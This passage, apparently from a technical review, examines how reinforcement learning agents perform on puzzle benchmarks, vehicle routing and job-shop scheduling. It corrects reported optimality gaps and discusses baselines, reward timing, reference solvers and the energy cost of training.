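The paper compares DreamerV3's 1,334 steps with an "optimal" figure of 217, which is an upper bound on the steps an optimal player would need, calculated from the size of the puzzle. In Netslide, where the player reassembles a network by sliding rows and columns, the bound is 2wh(w + h − 1) for a grid of width w and height h. For a 2 × 3 grid this gives 48 steps, but DreamerV3 needed only 12.0. Measured against the bound, DreamerV3 would have an optimality gap of −75%.

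Fifteen on a 2 × 2 grid is small enough to work out the true optimum. The three tiles and the gap have 12 reachable arrangements, and each leads to exactly two others, so the arrangements form a ring. The shortest solution takes at most 6 moves, compared with the paper's bound of 256, and averages 3.3 moves over the 11 unsolved arrangements.

Even random play beats that bound. If an arrangement is k moves from the solution in one direction around the ring and 12 − k in the other, random play solves it in k(12 − k) moves on average. The average over all unsolved starting positions is 26 moves. Only two of the four arrow keys move a tile at any time, so the random policy needs about 52 key presses, close to the 54 that Estermann and colleagues measured.

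Another problem with the overall figure of 217 is that it covers a different set of puzzles from the agents' averages. It equals the average bound over all 43 settings, including the five puzzles that no agent solved. Loopy alone contributes about half of the total, with a bound of 4,617 steps, though a human expert solved it at that size in about 41. Over the 38 settings behind DreamerV3's average, the bound averages 96 steps, and the human expert averaged about 18. DreamerV3's successful episodes were therefore about 6 times as long as the published "optimal" figure, 14 times as long as the bound for the same settings, and over 70 times as long as the human's solutions.

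### How training can end below random

As with Jumanji's hardest Rubik's Cubes, an agent cannot start to improve until random moves earn a reward, which can be very rare. In Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees, the random policy solved 44.3% of episodes and took 4,442 steps on average when it succeeded. At that rate, a training run of two million steps would contain about 265 episodes, 118 of them solved. In Keen, a number puzzle that random moves solve 0.5% of the time, a run of the same length would contain about one solution.

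The reward also arrives long after most of the choices that led to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking whether the reward lies beyond the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Stable Baselines 3, the library that supplied most of the agents, uses γ = 0.99 by default, which gives a horizon of 100 steps. At that setting, a reward 1,000 steps after an action counts for 0.004% of its full value.

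This explains why an agent might stay at the random level, but to fall below it, training has to make the policy worse. This probably happens because a lucky solution reinforces many actions that contributed nothing to it, while errors in the critic's predictions push the policy in other arbitrary directions. The policy gradually becomes confident in its actions without becoming good at the puzzles. The entropy term described for Jumanji's agent would counteract this, but its default weight for A2C and PPO in Stable Baselines 3 is zero. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which mostly zero rewards can make a policy settle too early in a local optimum.

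A policy that strongly favors one move in each position can get stuck in a loop. In Fifteen, an agent that presses left in one arrangement and right in the next can go back and forth forever, while the random policy eventually makes a different move.

As one remedy, Estermann and colleagues ended a training episode once the agent had visited the same state more than ten times. They tried this with DreamerV3 on ten puzzles, mostly at sizes meant for human beginners. The share of episodes solved rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with a limit of 100,000 steps per training episode, but barely changed with a limit of 10,000, going from 26.8% to 26.1%. The results for Sixteen, another sliding puzzle, were erratic. Early stopping raised the success rate from 23.5% to 57.0% with the longer limit but cut it from 25.5% to 2.9% with the shorter one. Loops may well contribute to the agents' failures, but this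 experiment is too noisy to show how much.

### What action masking changed

Most of the agents and the random policy could choose actions that had no effect, such as moving the cursor right when it was already at the right edge. Estermann and colleagues trained another version of PPO with a mask that removes these actions. The mask still allows moves that break the puzzle's rules, as long as they have an effect.

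Masking cut PPO's average from 1,604 steps to 814. These averages cover different sets of puzzles, but on the 31 puzzles that both versions sometimes solved, the average still fell by almost half, from 1,431 to 757. Across all 40 puzzles at their smallest size, the share of episodes PPO solved rose from about 50% to 69%, counting puzzles it never solved as 0%. Masked PPO also solved 34.9% of episodes of Pegs, which the unmasked agents and the random policy never solved.

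With the mask, PPO overtakes the random policy, which solves 64% on the same 40 puzzles. However, only PPO has the mask in this comparison. In Fifteen, the mask alone would cut the key presses a random policy needs from 52 to 26. The paper doesn't report a masked random policy, so it is unclear how much of PPO's lead comes from learning.

### From the smallest puzzles to the easiest human setting

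Estermann and colleagues also trained agents on three puzzles at the easiest preset meant for people. They chose puzzles that random moves still solved at least 10% of the time. The table shows the share of episodes solved.

| Puzzle | Random | PPO | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netslide, 2 × 3 | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Netslide, 3 × 3 | 11.0% | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| Same Game, 2 × 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
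| Same Game, 5 × 5 | 32.1% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| Untangle, 4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Untangle, 6 points | 96.9% | 96.2% | 82.0% |

On the larger versions, the only result above random is DreamerV3's on Netslide. Three more tiles were enough to reduce its success rate there from 100% to 22.4%, and its successful episodes averaged 3,586 steps, compared with about 41 for the human expert. (The paper's main text gives PPO 100% on the smaller Netslide. That figure seems to belong to an agent trained on screen images, while the 9.2% belongs to one that received the puzzle's internal state.)

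A larger grid can be easier. In Cube, the player rolls a cube around a grid to pick up coloured squares. DreamerV3 solved 22.5% of episodes on a 3 × 3 grid but all of them on a 4 × 4 grid, in about 21 steps. The human expert also needed fewer steps on the larger grid, 31 compared with 46.

### Later results with denser rewards

Later work has used parts of the benchmark. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) tests language models on Tents and finds that, on the instances the models can solve, the amount of reasoning grows roughly in proportion to puzzle size. In *Beyond Interpolation*, Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning with PPO agents on six of the puzzles.

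They made three main changes. Their agents used graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring parts of the puzzle. They removed the cursor, so the network chose an action for every cell at once. They also rewarded partial progress by giving the agent a point for each additional cell that matched the solution, compared with its best position so far. If its best position had 9 correct cells, the agent earned 2 points for reaching 11 and lost no points for falling back to 8.

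| Puzzle | Best agent in 2024 | Graph network in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loopy | 0% (3 × 3) | 68.8% (4 × 4) |
| Unruly | 0% (6 × 6) | 83.7% (6 × 6) |
| Mosaic | 29.4% (3 × 3) | 100% (4 × 4) |
| Tents | 45.0% (4 × 4) | 99.7% (5 × 5) |
| Light Up | 99.1% (3 × 3) | 99.3% (5 × 5) |
| Net | 100% (2 × 2) | 99.8% (4 × 4) |

The improvement on Tents stands out because the best agent of 2024 had barely exceeded the random policy's 44.3%. These results also show that reinforcement learning can do better on Loopy and Unruly than the earlier agents did. The Unruly result is less certain because the standard deviation across three training runs was 19 percentage points.

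When Grillo and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, their agents learned no reasonable policy, even with the graph network and without the cursor. The denser reward that made learning possible requires knowing the solution during training. A puzzle generator can supply the solution, but on large routing and scheduling problems agents usually have to learn from the quality of their own answers.

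## Routing: small gaps on familiar instances, large gaps on new ones

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers using reinforcement learning cut the gap on maps of 100 random cities from about 7% to about 1%.

In 2016, Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google trained a routing network by reinforcement learning. It read the cities one after another, so its representation of the map depended on the order in which they were listed. Kool and colleagues replaced it with a network that does not depend on that order, and Kwon and colleagues then improved the training method. The table shows each network's optimality gap when it builds one tour by greedy decoding.

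| Network | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues, 2016 | 1.30% | 4.39% | 6.96% |
| Kool and colleagues, 2018 | 0.34% | 1.76% | 4.53% |
| Kwon and colleagues, 2020 | 0.12% | 0.64% | 1.07% |

*A comparison of state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Schröder, Kastius and Schlosser, 2026) gives the figures for Bello's network. Its table also lists gaps of 273%, 456% and 671% for random tours, but these are the tour lengths as a percentage of the optimum, so the actual gaps are 173%, 356% and 571%.

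Kwon and colleagues got closer by building a tour from every starting city on eight rotated and mirrored copies of each map. With 100 cities, the best of these tours was on average 0.14% longer than the optimal tour. In all three projects, the test maps came from the same uniform distribution as the training maps.

### How the attention model builds a tour

Researchers usually call Kool and colleagues' network the attention model. Its encoder represents each city in relation to the whole map, and its decoder picks the cities one at a time.

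The encoder turns each city's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, the city's embedding, and then updates the embeddings in three rounds. In each round, it computes a query, a key and a value vector from each city's embedding. The dot product of city A's query and city B's key measures how relevant B is to A. The network turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and A receives the weighted sum of the other cities' values. Eight copies of this calculation run in parallel with different learned settings, so they can pick up different patterns, such as close neighbours or isolated cities.

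The decoder starts each step from the average of all the embeddings, the embedding of the first city and that of the current city. It uses attention again to gather information about the unvisited cities, then compares the result with each of them to get a score u. The probability of moving to city i is

p(i) = exp(10 tanh u(i)) / Σ exp(10 tanh u(j))

where the sum runs over the unvisited cities. The tanh function keeps every preference between −10 and 10, which prevents the network from ruling out a city completely and so helps it explore. If three cities remain with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, their preferences are 4.6, 2.0 and −2.9, and their probabilities are 93.3%, 6.6% and 0.05%.

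The encoder runs once per map, and only the small decoder runs at every step. This makes the network fast, but the embeddings don't change as cities drop out of the problem.

### Learning from several tours of the same map

POMO, a method by Kwon and colleagues, uses the fact that a tour can start at any of its cities. For a map with n cities, the network builds n tours, each from a different starting city. The training rule compares the length of each tour with a baseline b, the average length of all n tours.

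Suppose the network builds four tours around the corners of the unit square, three of length 4 and one of length 4.83. The average length is 4.21, so the three good tours are each 0.21 shorter than average and the poor one is 0.62 longer. Because all four tours use the same map, the comparison doesn't depend on whether the map is easy or hard.

The average includes the tour being evaluated, so b is not strictly independent of the choices made in that tour. This is harmless because subtracting the average of all n tours gives exactly (n − 1)/n times the result of subtracting the average of the other n − 1. With 50 cities, the update is only 2% smaller.

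A different problem appears late in training. Once the policy is good, its tours have almost the same length, and the differences that drive learning become tiny. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPref*, describe a newer family of methods that learn from pairs of tours instead. One such method minimizes

−log σ(α (log P(shorter tour) − log P(longer tour)))

where P is the probability that the policy builds that tour, α is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss depends on which tour is shorter but not on by how much. Gu and colleagues had a language model propose and refine such training objectives, and the resulting policies beat those from the best hand-designed preference objectives on two routing and two scheduling problems.

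### One comparison, five routing problems

Berto and colleagues used their RL4CO library to train agents with different baselines on five routing problems with 50 locations. Each agent trained for 250,000 steps. In the orienteering problem, the agent collects as much prize value as it can within a limited tour length. In the prize-collecting problem, it may skip cities but incurs a penalty for each one, and must still collect a minimum total prize. In pickup and delivery, it must visit each pickup point before the matching delivery point.

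| Problem | A2C | Greedy tour as baseline | POMO | Sym-NCO | Reference solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 2.22% | 1.41% | 0.89% | 0.47% | Concorde |
| Vehicle routing | 7.09% | 5.30% | 3.99% | 4.61% | HGS |
| Orienteering | 8.64% | 4.40% | 14.26% | 3.09% | Compass |
| Prize-collecting | 14.96% | 2.46% | 11.61% | 2.12% | OR-Tools |
| Pickup and delivery | 10.02% | 9.88% | 10.64% | 7.73% | LKH-3 |

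Sym-NCO is the variant that also averages over rotated and mirrored maps. Only Concorde proves its tours optimal, so the agents' true gaps on the other four problems may be somewhat larger.

POMO is the best method on vehicle routing but the worst on orienteering. Berto and colleagues explain that a good orienteering tour visits only some of the locations, but POMO starts one tour at each location, including those a good tour would skip. These bad starts make the average over the tours a poor baseline. The same argument applies to the prize-collecting problem.

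They attribute A2C's weak results to its critic, which has to predict the length of a good tour before the agent has built one, a task almost as hard as solving the problem. But their PPO agent also relies on a critic, and it had gaps of only 0.92% on the travelling salesman problem and 2.45% on the prize-collecting problem. The critic alone therefore can't explain A2C's 14.96% gap.

The comparison also favours POMO and Sym-NCO because their encoders have six layers instead of three. When Berto and colleagues gave the greedy-tour method the larger encoder and trained it on as many samples as POMO, its gap on vehicle routing fell from 5.30% to 4.31%. Its travelling salesman tours averaged 5.73 in length, the same as Sym-NCO's. Much of the apparent advantage of newer training methods may therefore come from a larger network and more training.

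The timing of the reward mattered even more. With 50 cities, an agent rewarded after every leg produced tours averaging 7.05, about 24% longer than optimal. An agent rewarded only at the end averaged 5.81, about 2% longer than optimal, although the total reward is the same either way. The agent rewarded after every leg did no better than the nearest-neighbour rule, whose tours average 7.00. This is probably because each move gets too much credit for its own short leg and too little blame for the long legs it causes later.

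### Agents trained on 20 cities

Schröder and colleagues compared standard reinforcement learning algorithms using the attention model's architecture. They tuned each algorithm on maps with 20 cities, where optimal tours average 3.84 and random tours 10.43, then tested the agents on larger maps without further training. The gaps in the table are calculated from the agents' average tour lengths and the optimal averages of 3.84, 5.70 and 7.76.

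| Agent | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.6% |
| PPO | 2.3% | 11.8% | 25.8% |
| DQN | 2.3% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| A2C | 2.7% | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Policy gradient without a baseline | 5.9% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| SAC, trained on 15 and 25 cities | 1.7% | 6.7% | 16.2% |

SAC (soft actor-critic), which adds a bonus for keeping choices varied during training, did best at every size. PPO and DQN performed equally well at 20 cities, but DQN fell well behind at 100. DQN chooses each move by predicting how long the rest of the tour will be, and that length depends heavily on how many cities are left. An agent trained only on 20-city tours has never predicted the length of a route through 80. SAC makes similar predictions during training, but a separate policy network picks the moves afterwards.

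All of these agents are far better than random. Even the worst run in the study, which used an older form of policy gradient without a baseline, reached an average tour length of 4.20 on 20 cities. This is 9% above the optimum but gives a random-normalised score of 94.5%.

Kool and colleagues' network had a gap of 4.53% on 100 cities after training at that size. It also trained for longer, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of SAC's 19.6% gap probably comes from the unfamiliar size. Training on a mix of two sizes helped a little, although neither size was close to 100 cities.

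The ranking also changed on the orienteering problem. With 20 locations, the best possible average prize is 5.39. DQN collected 5.10, SAC 5.02, and policy gradient with Kool and colleagues' baseline about 4.85. This policy gradient method had tied with SAC for first place on the travelling salesman problem in the training runs.

### From 50 cities to 1,000

Berto and colleagues ran a similar test on much larger maps. They took a POMO agent trained on 50-city maps, ran it on uniformly random maps with up to 1,000 cities, and compared its tours with Concorde's.

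| Cities | Optimal length | POMO's length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.72 | 13.15 | 22.7% |
| 500 | 16.54 | 29.96 | 81.1% |
| 1,000 | 23.13 | 58.01 | 150.8% |

The paper reports a gap of 29.3% at 200 cities, calculated with a divisor of 10.17. That divisor looks like a misprint, since the paper gives 10.72 for the other agent in the same test and again in a separate experiment.

With 1,000 cities, POMO's tours are two and a half times as long as the optimal ones. The nearest-neighbour rule produces tours only about 25% longer than optimal on maps of this kind. But a random tour of 1,000 cities has an average length of about 521, so POMO's random-normalised score is still 93%.

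Berto and colleagues found that POMO and Sym-NCO, which did best at the training size, tended to lose more performance on smaller or larger maps than did agents trained with the simpler greedy-tour baseline. They suggest that the more sophisticated methods overfit to the number of cities in training.

### Benchmark maps instead of random ones

Real customers are seldom spread evenly over a square. CVRPLIB is a public library of vehicle routing instances with varied layouts, demands and vehicle capacities. Berto and colleagues tested three agents on it, all trained on instances with 50 customers. The first was trained only on uniform maps, the second on several kinds of layout, and the third on several variants of the routing problem, such as routes with time windows. All three could try every starting customer on eight copies of each map.

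| CVRPLIB set | Uniform maps | Several layouts | Several problem variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.13% | 2.97% | 3.20% |
| B | 3.41% | 3.26% | 4.06% |
| E | 5.04% | 5.07% | 4.82% |
| F | 13.52% | 13.66% | 12.09% |
| M | 16.37% | 16.03% | 13.58% |
| P | 6.72% | 5.04% | 3.72% |
| X | 16.80% | 23.69% | 16.69% |

The instances in set A have fewer than 80 customers, while those in set X have between 100 and 1,000. The increase in the gap from about 3% to about 17% therefore reflects both size and layout. Training on several layouts at a single size helped slightly on set A but made the gap on set X much larger.

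Training on several problem variants helped the agent on sets M and P, improved its results on set X by only a tenth of a percentage point, and made them worse on sets A and B. Berto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such training significantly improves generalisation.

### The 2026 survey of neural routing solvers

Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, review 344 methods and test a selection of the best, including several designed for unfamiliar instances. They first ran the usual test on uniform maps, then collected 228 travelling salesman instances with up to 100,000 cities from public benchmarks, including maps of real countries and circuit layouts. In the second test, each method had to use one trained model for every instance and build its solutions greedily.

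The table shows LKH-3, two simple rules and three networks trained by reinforcement learning. The reference is LKH-3 on the uniform maps and the best-known solutions on the benchmarks. The last column also shows how many of the 50 largest instances each method solved.

| Method | Uniform, 1,000 cities | Benchmarks, under 1,000 | Benchmarks, 1,000 to 10,000 | Benchmarks, 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
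| Nearest neighbour | 25.0% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% (50) |
| Random insertion | 13.1% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% (50) |
| ICAM | 1.6% | 6.5% | 16.6% | 21.3% (19) |
| INViT | 5.2% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 11.5% (42) |
| L2R | 4.5% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% (50) |
| LKH-3 | 0% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% (50) |

ICAM has the smallest gap of the three networks on uniform maps, but on the larger benchmark instances it does worse than random insertion, which involves no learning. Part of the change is because ICAM could use eight copies of each map only on the uniform maps. L2R built a single greedy tour in both tests, and its gap still roughly doubled, from 4.5% on uniform maps with 1,000 cities to 9.2% on benchmark instances with 1,000 to 10,000.

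Some averages also look too good because they leave out failures. ICAM's average gap of 21.3% covers only the 19 large instances it solved. On the other 31, it ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or produced a tour over twice as long as the best-known one.

L2R considers only a limited set of candidate cities at each step, and Ba and colleagues note that every method that solved all the instances limited its options in a similar way. They blame the poor results mainly on training with too narrow a range of maps, rather than on a fundamental limit of neural networks. That is plausible, but the mixed results on CVRPLIB show that more varied training maps don't always help.

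Some learned methods match the best classical solvers on familiar maps. GenSCO, which uses a generative network to rebuild large parts of a tour, came within 0.0003% of LKH-3 on uniform maps with 100 cities. It took two minutes for the whole test set, compared with eleven for LKH-3, although it used a graphics card. On the benchmark instances with fewer than 1,000 cities, its gap was 14.6%. It ran there without the simple local search that had improved its tours in the earlier test, so the full version would probably have done better.

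Ba and colleagues reject several published claims that learned methods outperform the best heuristics. Some of those studies used settings that put the classical solver at a disadvantage. For example, the length of LKH-3's first phase grows by default with the number of cities. When Ba and colleagues fixed it at 1,000, LKH-3's gap on the largest instances fell from 0.08% to 0.05%, and its running time fell by about a quarter.

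Other studies compared their networks with solvers that are no longer the strongest, which can make the gap look smaller. On six vehicle routing instances with at least 10,000 customers, HGS ended 7.9% above the best-known solutions when given one second for every three customers. AILS-II, a newer heuristic, ended 1.6% above them with the same time limit. L2R's gap to the best-known solutions was 11.1%, but it would have been about 3% measured against HGS and about 9% against AILS-II.

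### Learning one city at a time

Delivery companies usually serve the same area every day, which makes generalisation easier. Chin and Schiffer (2026), in *Neural Cluster First, Route Second*, trained a network on a fixed set of possible customer locations, with different customers and demands in each instance. The network assigns customers to vehicles, and a separate solver finds each vehicle's route. When trained on instances with 100 customers and tested on instances with 1,000, the method had a gap of 3.77% to HGS. With customer locations that were not in the training set, the gap was 4.08%.

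The network learned from an expert solver's solutions, so this isn't a reinforcement learning result. Its task was also easier than that of an agent that faces a new map each time. Even so, its estimates of which customers belong together worked best on instances with about 100 customers, and a classical formula from 1981 gave better results on larger ones.

### When the reference runs out of time

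The choice of reference solver hardly matters for problems with 50 customers. In Berto and colleagues' vehicle routing test, LKH-3's solutions were 0.10% worse than those of HGS, so measuring POMO against LKH-3 instead of HGS would reduce its gap from 3.99% to 3.89%. With thousands of customers, the choice can determine whether a learned method appears to beat the reference solver.

GLOP's gap of −22% at 7,000 customers is such a case. Berto and colleagues report an average total route length of 245.0 for LKH-3 after 501 seconds and 190.1 for the best version of GLOP after 3.9 seconds. In this version, a network trained by reinforcement learning divides the customers into groups, and LKH-3 itself finds the route through each group.

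GLOP's routes are valid, so the average optimum can't be higher than 190.1, and LKH-3's solutions to the undivided problem must be at least 29% above it. Using LKH-3 as the reference also makes poor methods look closer to optimal than they are. The attention model on its own produces routes with an average total length of 354.3, which is 45% above LKH-3 but at least 86% above the optimum.

For instances with 10,000 and 20,000 customers, the reference is HGS run for four and six hours per instance, respectively. The same version of GLOP finds solutions 3.1% and 4.8% worse than this reference, but takes only 5 and 18 seconds.

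GLOP's performance at 10,000 customers depends on the classical solver LKH-3. The gap is 3.1% when LKH-3 finds the route through each group, 10.6% when the attention model does, and 17.5% when random insertion does.

### Solution quality over time

A single gap describes one moment in a search, and a solver that is ahead after one second may be behind after a minute. The primal integral measures the whole course of a search up to a time limit T. If c(t) is the cost of the best solution found by time t and r is the reference cost, then

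primal integral = 100 × (average of c(t) from 0 to T / r − 1)

The primal integral is a solver's average optimality gap over the time limit. Suppose the reference cost is 100 and the limit is 100 seconds. Solver A immediately finds a solution of cost 105 and never improves it, so its primal integral is 5. Solver B has a solution of cost 200 for the first ten seconds and one of cost 101 after that. Its primal integral is 10.9, even though it finishes much closer to the reference.

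Berto and colleagues used this measure on maps with 50 cities. DACT and NeuOpt, two networks that start from a random tour and improve it step by step, had primal integrals of 2.99 and 2.26. Sampling many tours from POMO gave 0.08. When DACT and NeuOpt started from POMO's tours instead of random ones, their primal integrals fell to 0.08 and 0.04. Much of their disadvantage therefore came from time spent repairing bad starting tours. The result also depends on the time limit T, since a longer one gives the early stages less weight.

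Comparing times is difficult in itself, because networks usually run on graphics cards and classical solvers on ordinary processors. In 2022, the operations researchers Luca Accorsi, Andrea Lodi and Daniele Vigo published guidelines for testing machine learning methods on vehicle routing. Berto and colleagues draw on them when they have to compare times from different machines. They give each machine a score s, based on public speed ratings of its processors and graphics cards, and convert a time t₁ on machine 1 into

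t₂ = t₁ × s₁ / s₂

Ten seconds on a machine with twice the score of the reference machine therefore count as 20 seconds.

This conversion doesn't determine how many instances a solver should handle at once. A graphics card can process hundreds of small instances together, so the time per instance looks very short, but a company with one urgent problem can't benefit from that. Berto and colleagues consider the time for a single instance more realistic. They report it for their largest problems but time whole batches for smaller ones, as is usual in the field.

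### The energy cost of training

A trained network can use little energy to run, but training it also uses energy. Afifi measured how many instances a network trained with POMO must solve before the energy it saves compared with HGS equals the energy used to train it. Both the networks and HGS had to stay within 5% of the reference, on average and in the tail.

On an ordinary workstation, training the attention model for 50 customers took 4.62 million joules. The network then used 6.60 joules per instance, compared with 40.69 for HGS with a ten-second limit, so its savings offset the training energy after about 135,000 instances. With 100 customers, the network used more energy per instance than HGS at normal precision. After Afifi switched it to less precise arithmetic, it used less than HGS, but offsetting the training energy took over a million instances.

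However, HGS needs far less than ten seconds to meet the 5% limit. With 50 customers, ten iterations were enough and used 0.184 joules, about one thirty-sixth of what the network used. With 100 customers, 30 iterations were enough and used 1.025 joules. None of the networks that met the limit used less energy than these short runs, so using them would never save the energy spent on training.

The networks would have used less energy with greedy decoding, but in the workstation tests the greedy solutions did not meet the 5% limit. One network with greedy decoding met a 10% limit on instances with 100 customers, and it used less energy than the short HGS run that Afifi had selected. It would have to solve about 103 million instances before the energy it saved equalled the energy used to train it.

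## Scheduling: learned dispatching on job-shop problems

Learned methods fall further short in scheduling than in routing. On 100-city maps like those it was trained on, Kwon and colleagues' network came within about 1% of the optimum with one greedy tour. Recent learned methods for job-shop problems are still 6% to 8% above the reference solutions, even with only 15 jobs and 15 machines.

In the job-shop problem, each job consists of operations that need particular machines. The goal is to schedule the operations to minimize the makespan, the time when the last job finishes. Each machine runs one operation at a time, without interruption. Jumanji's JobShop environment uses the same problem. Researchers write the size of an instance as jobs × machines, so a 15×15 instance typically has 225 operations.

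Factories often use priority dispatching rules, which build a schedule one operation at a time by choosing the job that ranks first by a simple measure. Shortest processing time (SPT) picks the job whose next operation is shortest. Most work remaining (MWR) picks the job with the most processing time left, and most operations remaining (MOR) picks the one with the most operations left.

### Two jobs on two machines

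Suppose job 1 needs machine A for 3 hours and then machine B for 4 hours, while job 2 needs A for 2 hours and then B for 1 hour. (In general, jobs can visit the machines in different orders.)

The shortest-processing-time rule (SPT) starts with job 2, which finishes on machine A at hour 2 and on machine B at hour 3. Job 1 then uses A from hour 2 to 5 and B from hour 5 to 9, so the makespan is 9 hours. The most-work-remaining rule (MWR) starts with job 1, which finishes on A at hour 3 and on B at hour 7. Job 2 uses A from hour 3 to 5, waits for B until hour 7, and finishes at hour 8, so the makespan is 8 hours.

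No schedule is shorter than 8 hours. If job 1 goes first on A, machine B is idle until hour 3 and then has 5 hours of work. If job 2 goes first, job 1 can't start until hour 2 and needs 7 hours. MWR is therefore optimal here, and SPT has a gap of 12.5%.

A masked random policy repeatedly picks one of the unfinished jobs and puts its next operation at the end of the queue for the machine that operation requires. There are six possible orders.

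| Jobs picked | Probability | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1/8 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1/8 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/8 | 10 |

The average is 8.875 hours, a gap of 10.9%, so SPT does slightly worse than random on this instance.

The random average depends on how the environment places operations. In the last order, job 2 uses B from hour 9 to 10, although B was idle from hour 2 to 5. If the environment fills such idle periods, this makespan drops to 9 and the random average to 8.75. Other environments advance a clock and start an operation whenever its job and its machine are both free. This rules out both 10-hour schedules and lowers the random average to 8.5, only 6.25% above the optimum.

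### Learning to Dispatch

*Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) replaced the priority rule with a neural network. It represents a partial schedule as a graph with one node per operation. Arrows connect each job's consecutive operations, and an undirected link joins every two operations that need the same machine. Scheduling means directing each link from the earlier operation to the later one without creating a loop. The example has two such links and therefore four schedules, with makespans of 8, 9, 10 and 10.

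For each operation, the network receives a number indicating whether the agent has already scheduled it and a lower bound on its finishing time. The bound ignores any future waiting for machines. The bounds start at 3 and 7 for job 1's two operations, and at 2 and 3 for job 2's.

A graph neural network updates each node twice using information from its neighbours. It leaves out links that don't yet have a direction to save computation. It then scores every operation that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. The same calculation applies to every node, so a network trained on small instances also runs on larger ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy for each instance size with PPO, using 40,000 random instances.

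The reward for each step is minus the increase in the largest lower bound, so the rewards add up to the initial bound minus the makespan. In the SPT schedule, the largest bound stays at 7 while the agent schedules both operations of job 2, then rises to 9 when the agent places job 1 on machine A from hour 2 to 5. The agent therefore receives its penalty of 2 at the third choice, although its mistake was the first choice.

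Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on two public problem collections, Taillard's (1993) and Demirkol's (1998), and it beat all four dispatching rules they had programmed. The table compares its gap to the best-known solutions with that of MOR, the strongest of the four rules on average. The last column gives the gap for a second implementation of MOR, from *Self-Labeling the Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (Corsini, Porrello and colleagues, 2024).

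| Instances | MOR, 2020 version | Learning to Dispatch | MOR, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taillard 15×15 | 45.0% | 26.0% | 20.4% |
| Taillard 30×20 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 26.8% |
| Taillard 50×20 | 37.9% | 26.5% | 16.8% |
| Taillard 100×20 | 20.2% | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| Demirkol 30×20 | 52.0% | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Demirkol 50×15 | 40.8% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Demirkol 50×20 | 49.6% | 38.9% | 36.8% |

In every row, the learned agent beats the earlier version of the rule but loses to the later one. This surprised Corsini and colleagues, who think the cause is probably how Zhang and colleagues coded the rules.

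Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, had already found a similar difference for MWR. On Taillard's ten 30×20 instances, MWR's average makespan was 3,193 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 2,449 in Tassel and colleagues' environment, which are gaps of 64% and 26%. They explain that their environment uses a clock and considers only jobs that can start at the current time. It also has some hand-written restrictions that help the rules. The learned agent's apparent success in 2020 was therefore largely due to weak baselines.

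The choice of rule matters too. In Corsini and colleagues' tests, MOR beats SPT on Taillard's instances (20.1% versus 27.4%) but loses to it on Demirkol's (33.7% versus 30.0%). *Learning to schedule job-shop problems* (2021) similarly reports that MOR generally did well but did much worse on one benchmark set.

### Training on a single instance

Tassel and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on each test instance for ten minutes and kept the best schedule it found during training. The agent never has to handle any other instance, so training is a form of search.

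At each moment, the agent starts a job or waits. Its reward is the length of the operation it starts minus any idle time this creates on the machines. A mask removes choices that are unlikely to help, such as waiting when five or more jobs could start. The mask also gives priority to jobs that will need other machines afterwards.

The table shows the gaps to the best-known solutions on 30×20 instances, calculated from the average makespans. The first in, first out (FIFO) rule picks the job that has waited longest. OR-Tools is Google's optimisation library.

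| Method | Taillard (10 instances) | Demirkol (5 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Dispatch | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| FIFO | 30.9% | 28.9% |
| MWR | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Agent trained on each instance | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| OR-Tools | 5.6% | 4.7% |

The agent's gap was roughly half that of the best rule, but the comparison favors the agent. Each rule produced one schedule in under a second, while the agent had ten minutes and could keep the best of many schedules. Tassel and colleagues don't report how well random scheduling would have done in the same environment in ten minutes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning. They also chose the agent's settings using one of the ten Taillard instances. Training for longer didn't help because PPO got stuck in a local optimum.

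### Flexible job shops

In a flexible job shop, some operations can run on any of several machines, often at different speeds, so the agent must choose a machine as well as an operation. *RESCHED* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two jobs, two machines and four operations in which reordering the operations and reassigning them to different machines cuts the makespan from 7 to 6.

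Berto and colleagues started from an earlier reinforcement learning policy for this problem and replaced parts of its network.

| Network | 10×5 | 20×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| New encoder | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| New encoder and decoder | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Same network, best of 128 schedules | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The new encoder, MatNet, is designed to capture how operations and machines relate, and the new decoder uses the selection mechanism from Kool and colleagues' attention model. If the training was otherwise equivalent, the old network caused more than two thirds of the gap at 10×5. Sampling then removed most of the remaining gap, which means the policy could already produce much better schedules than the one it produced greedily.

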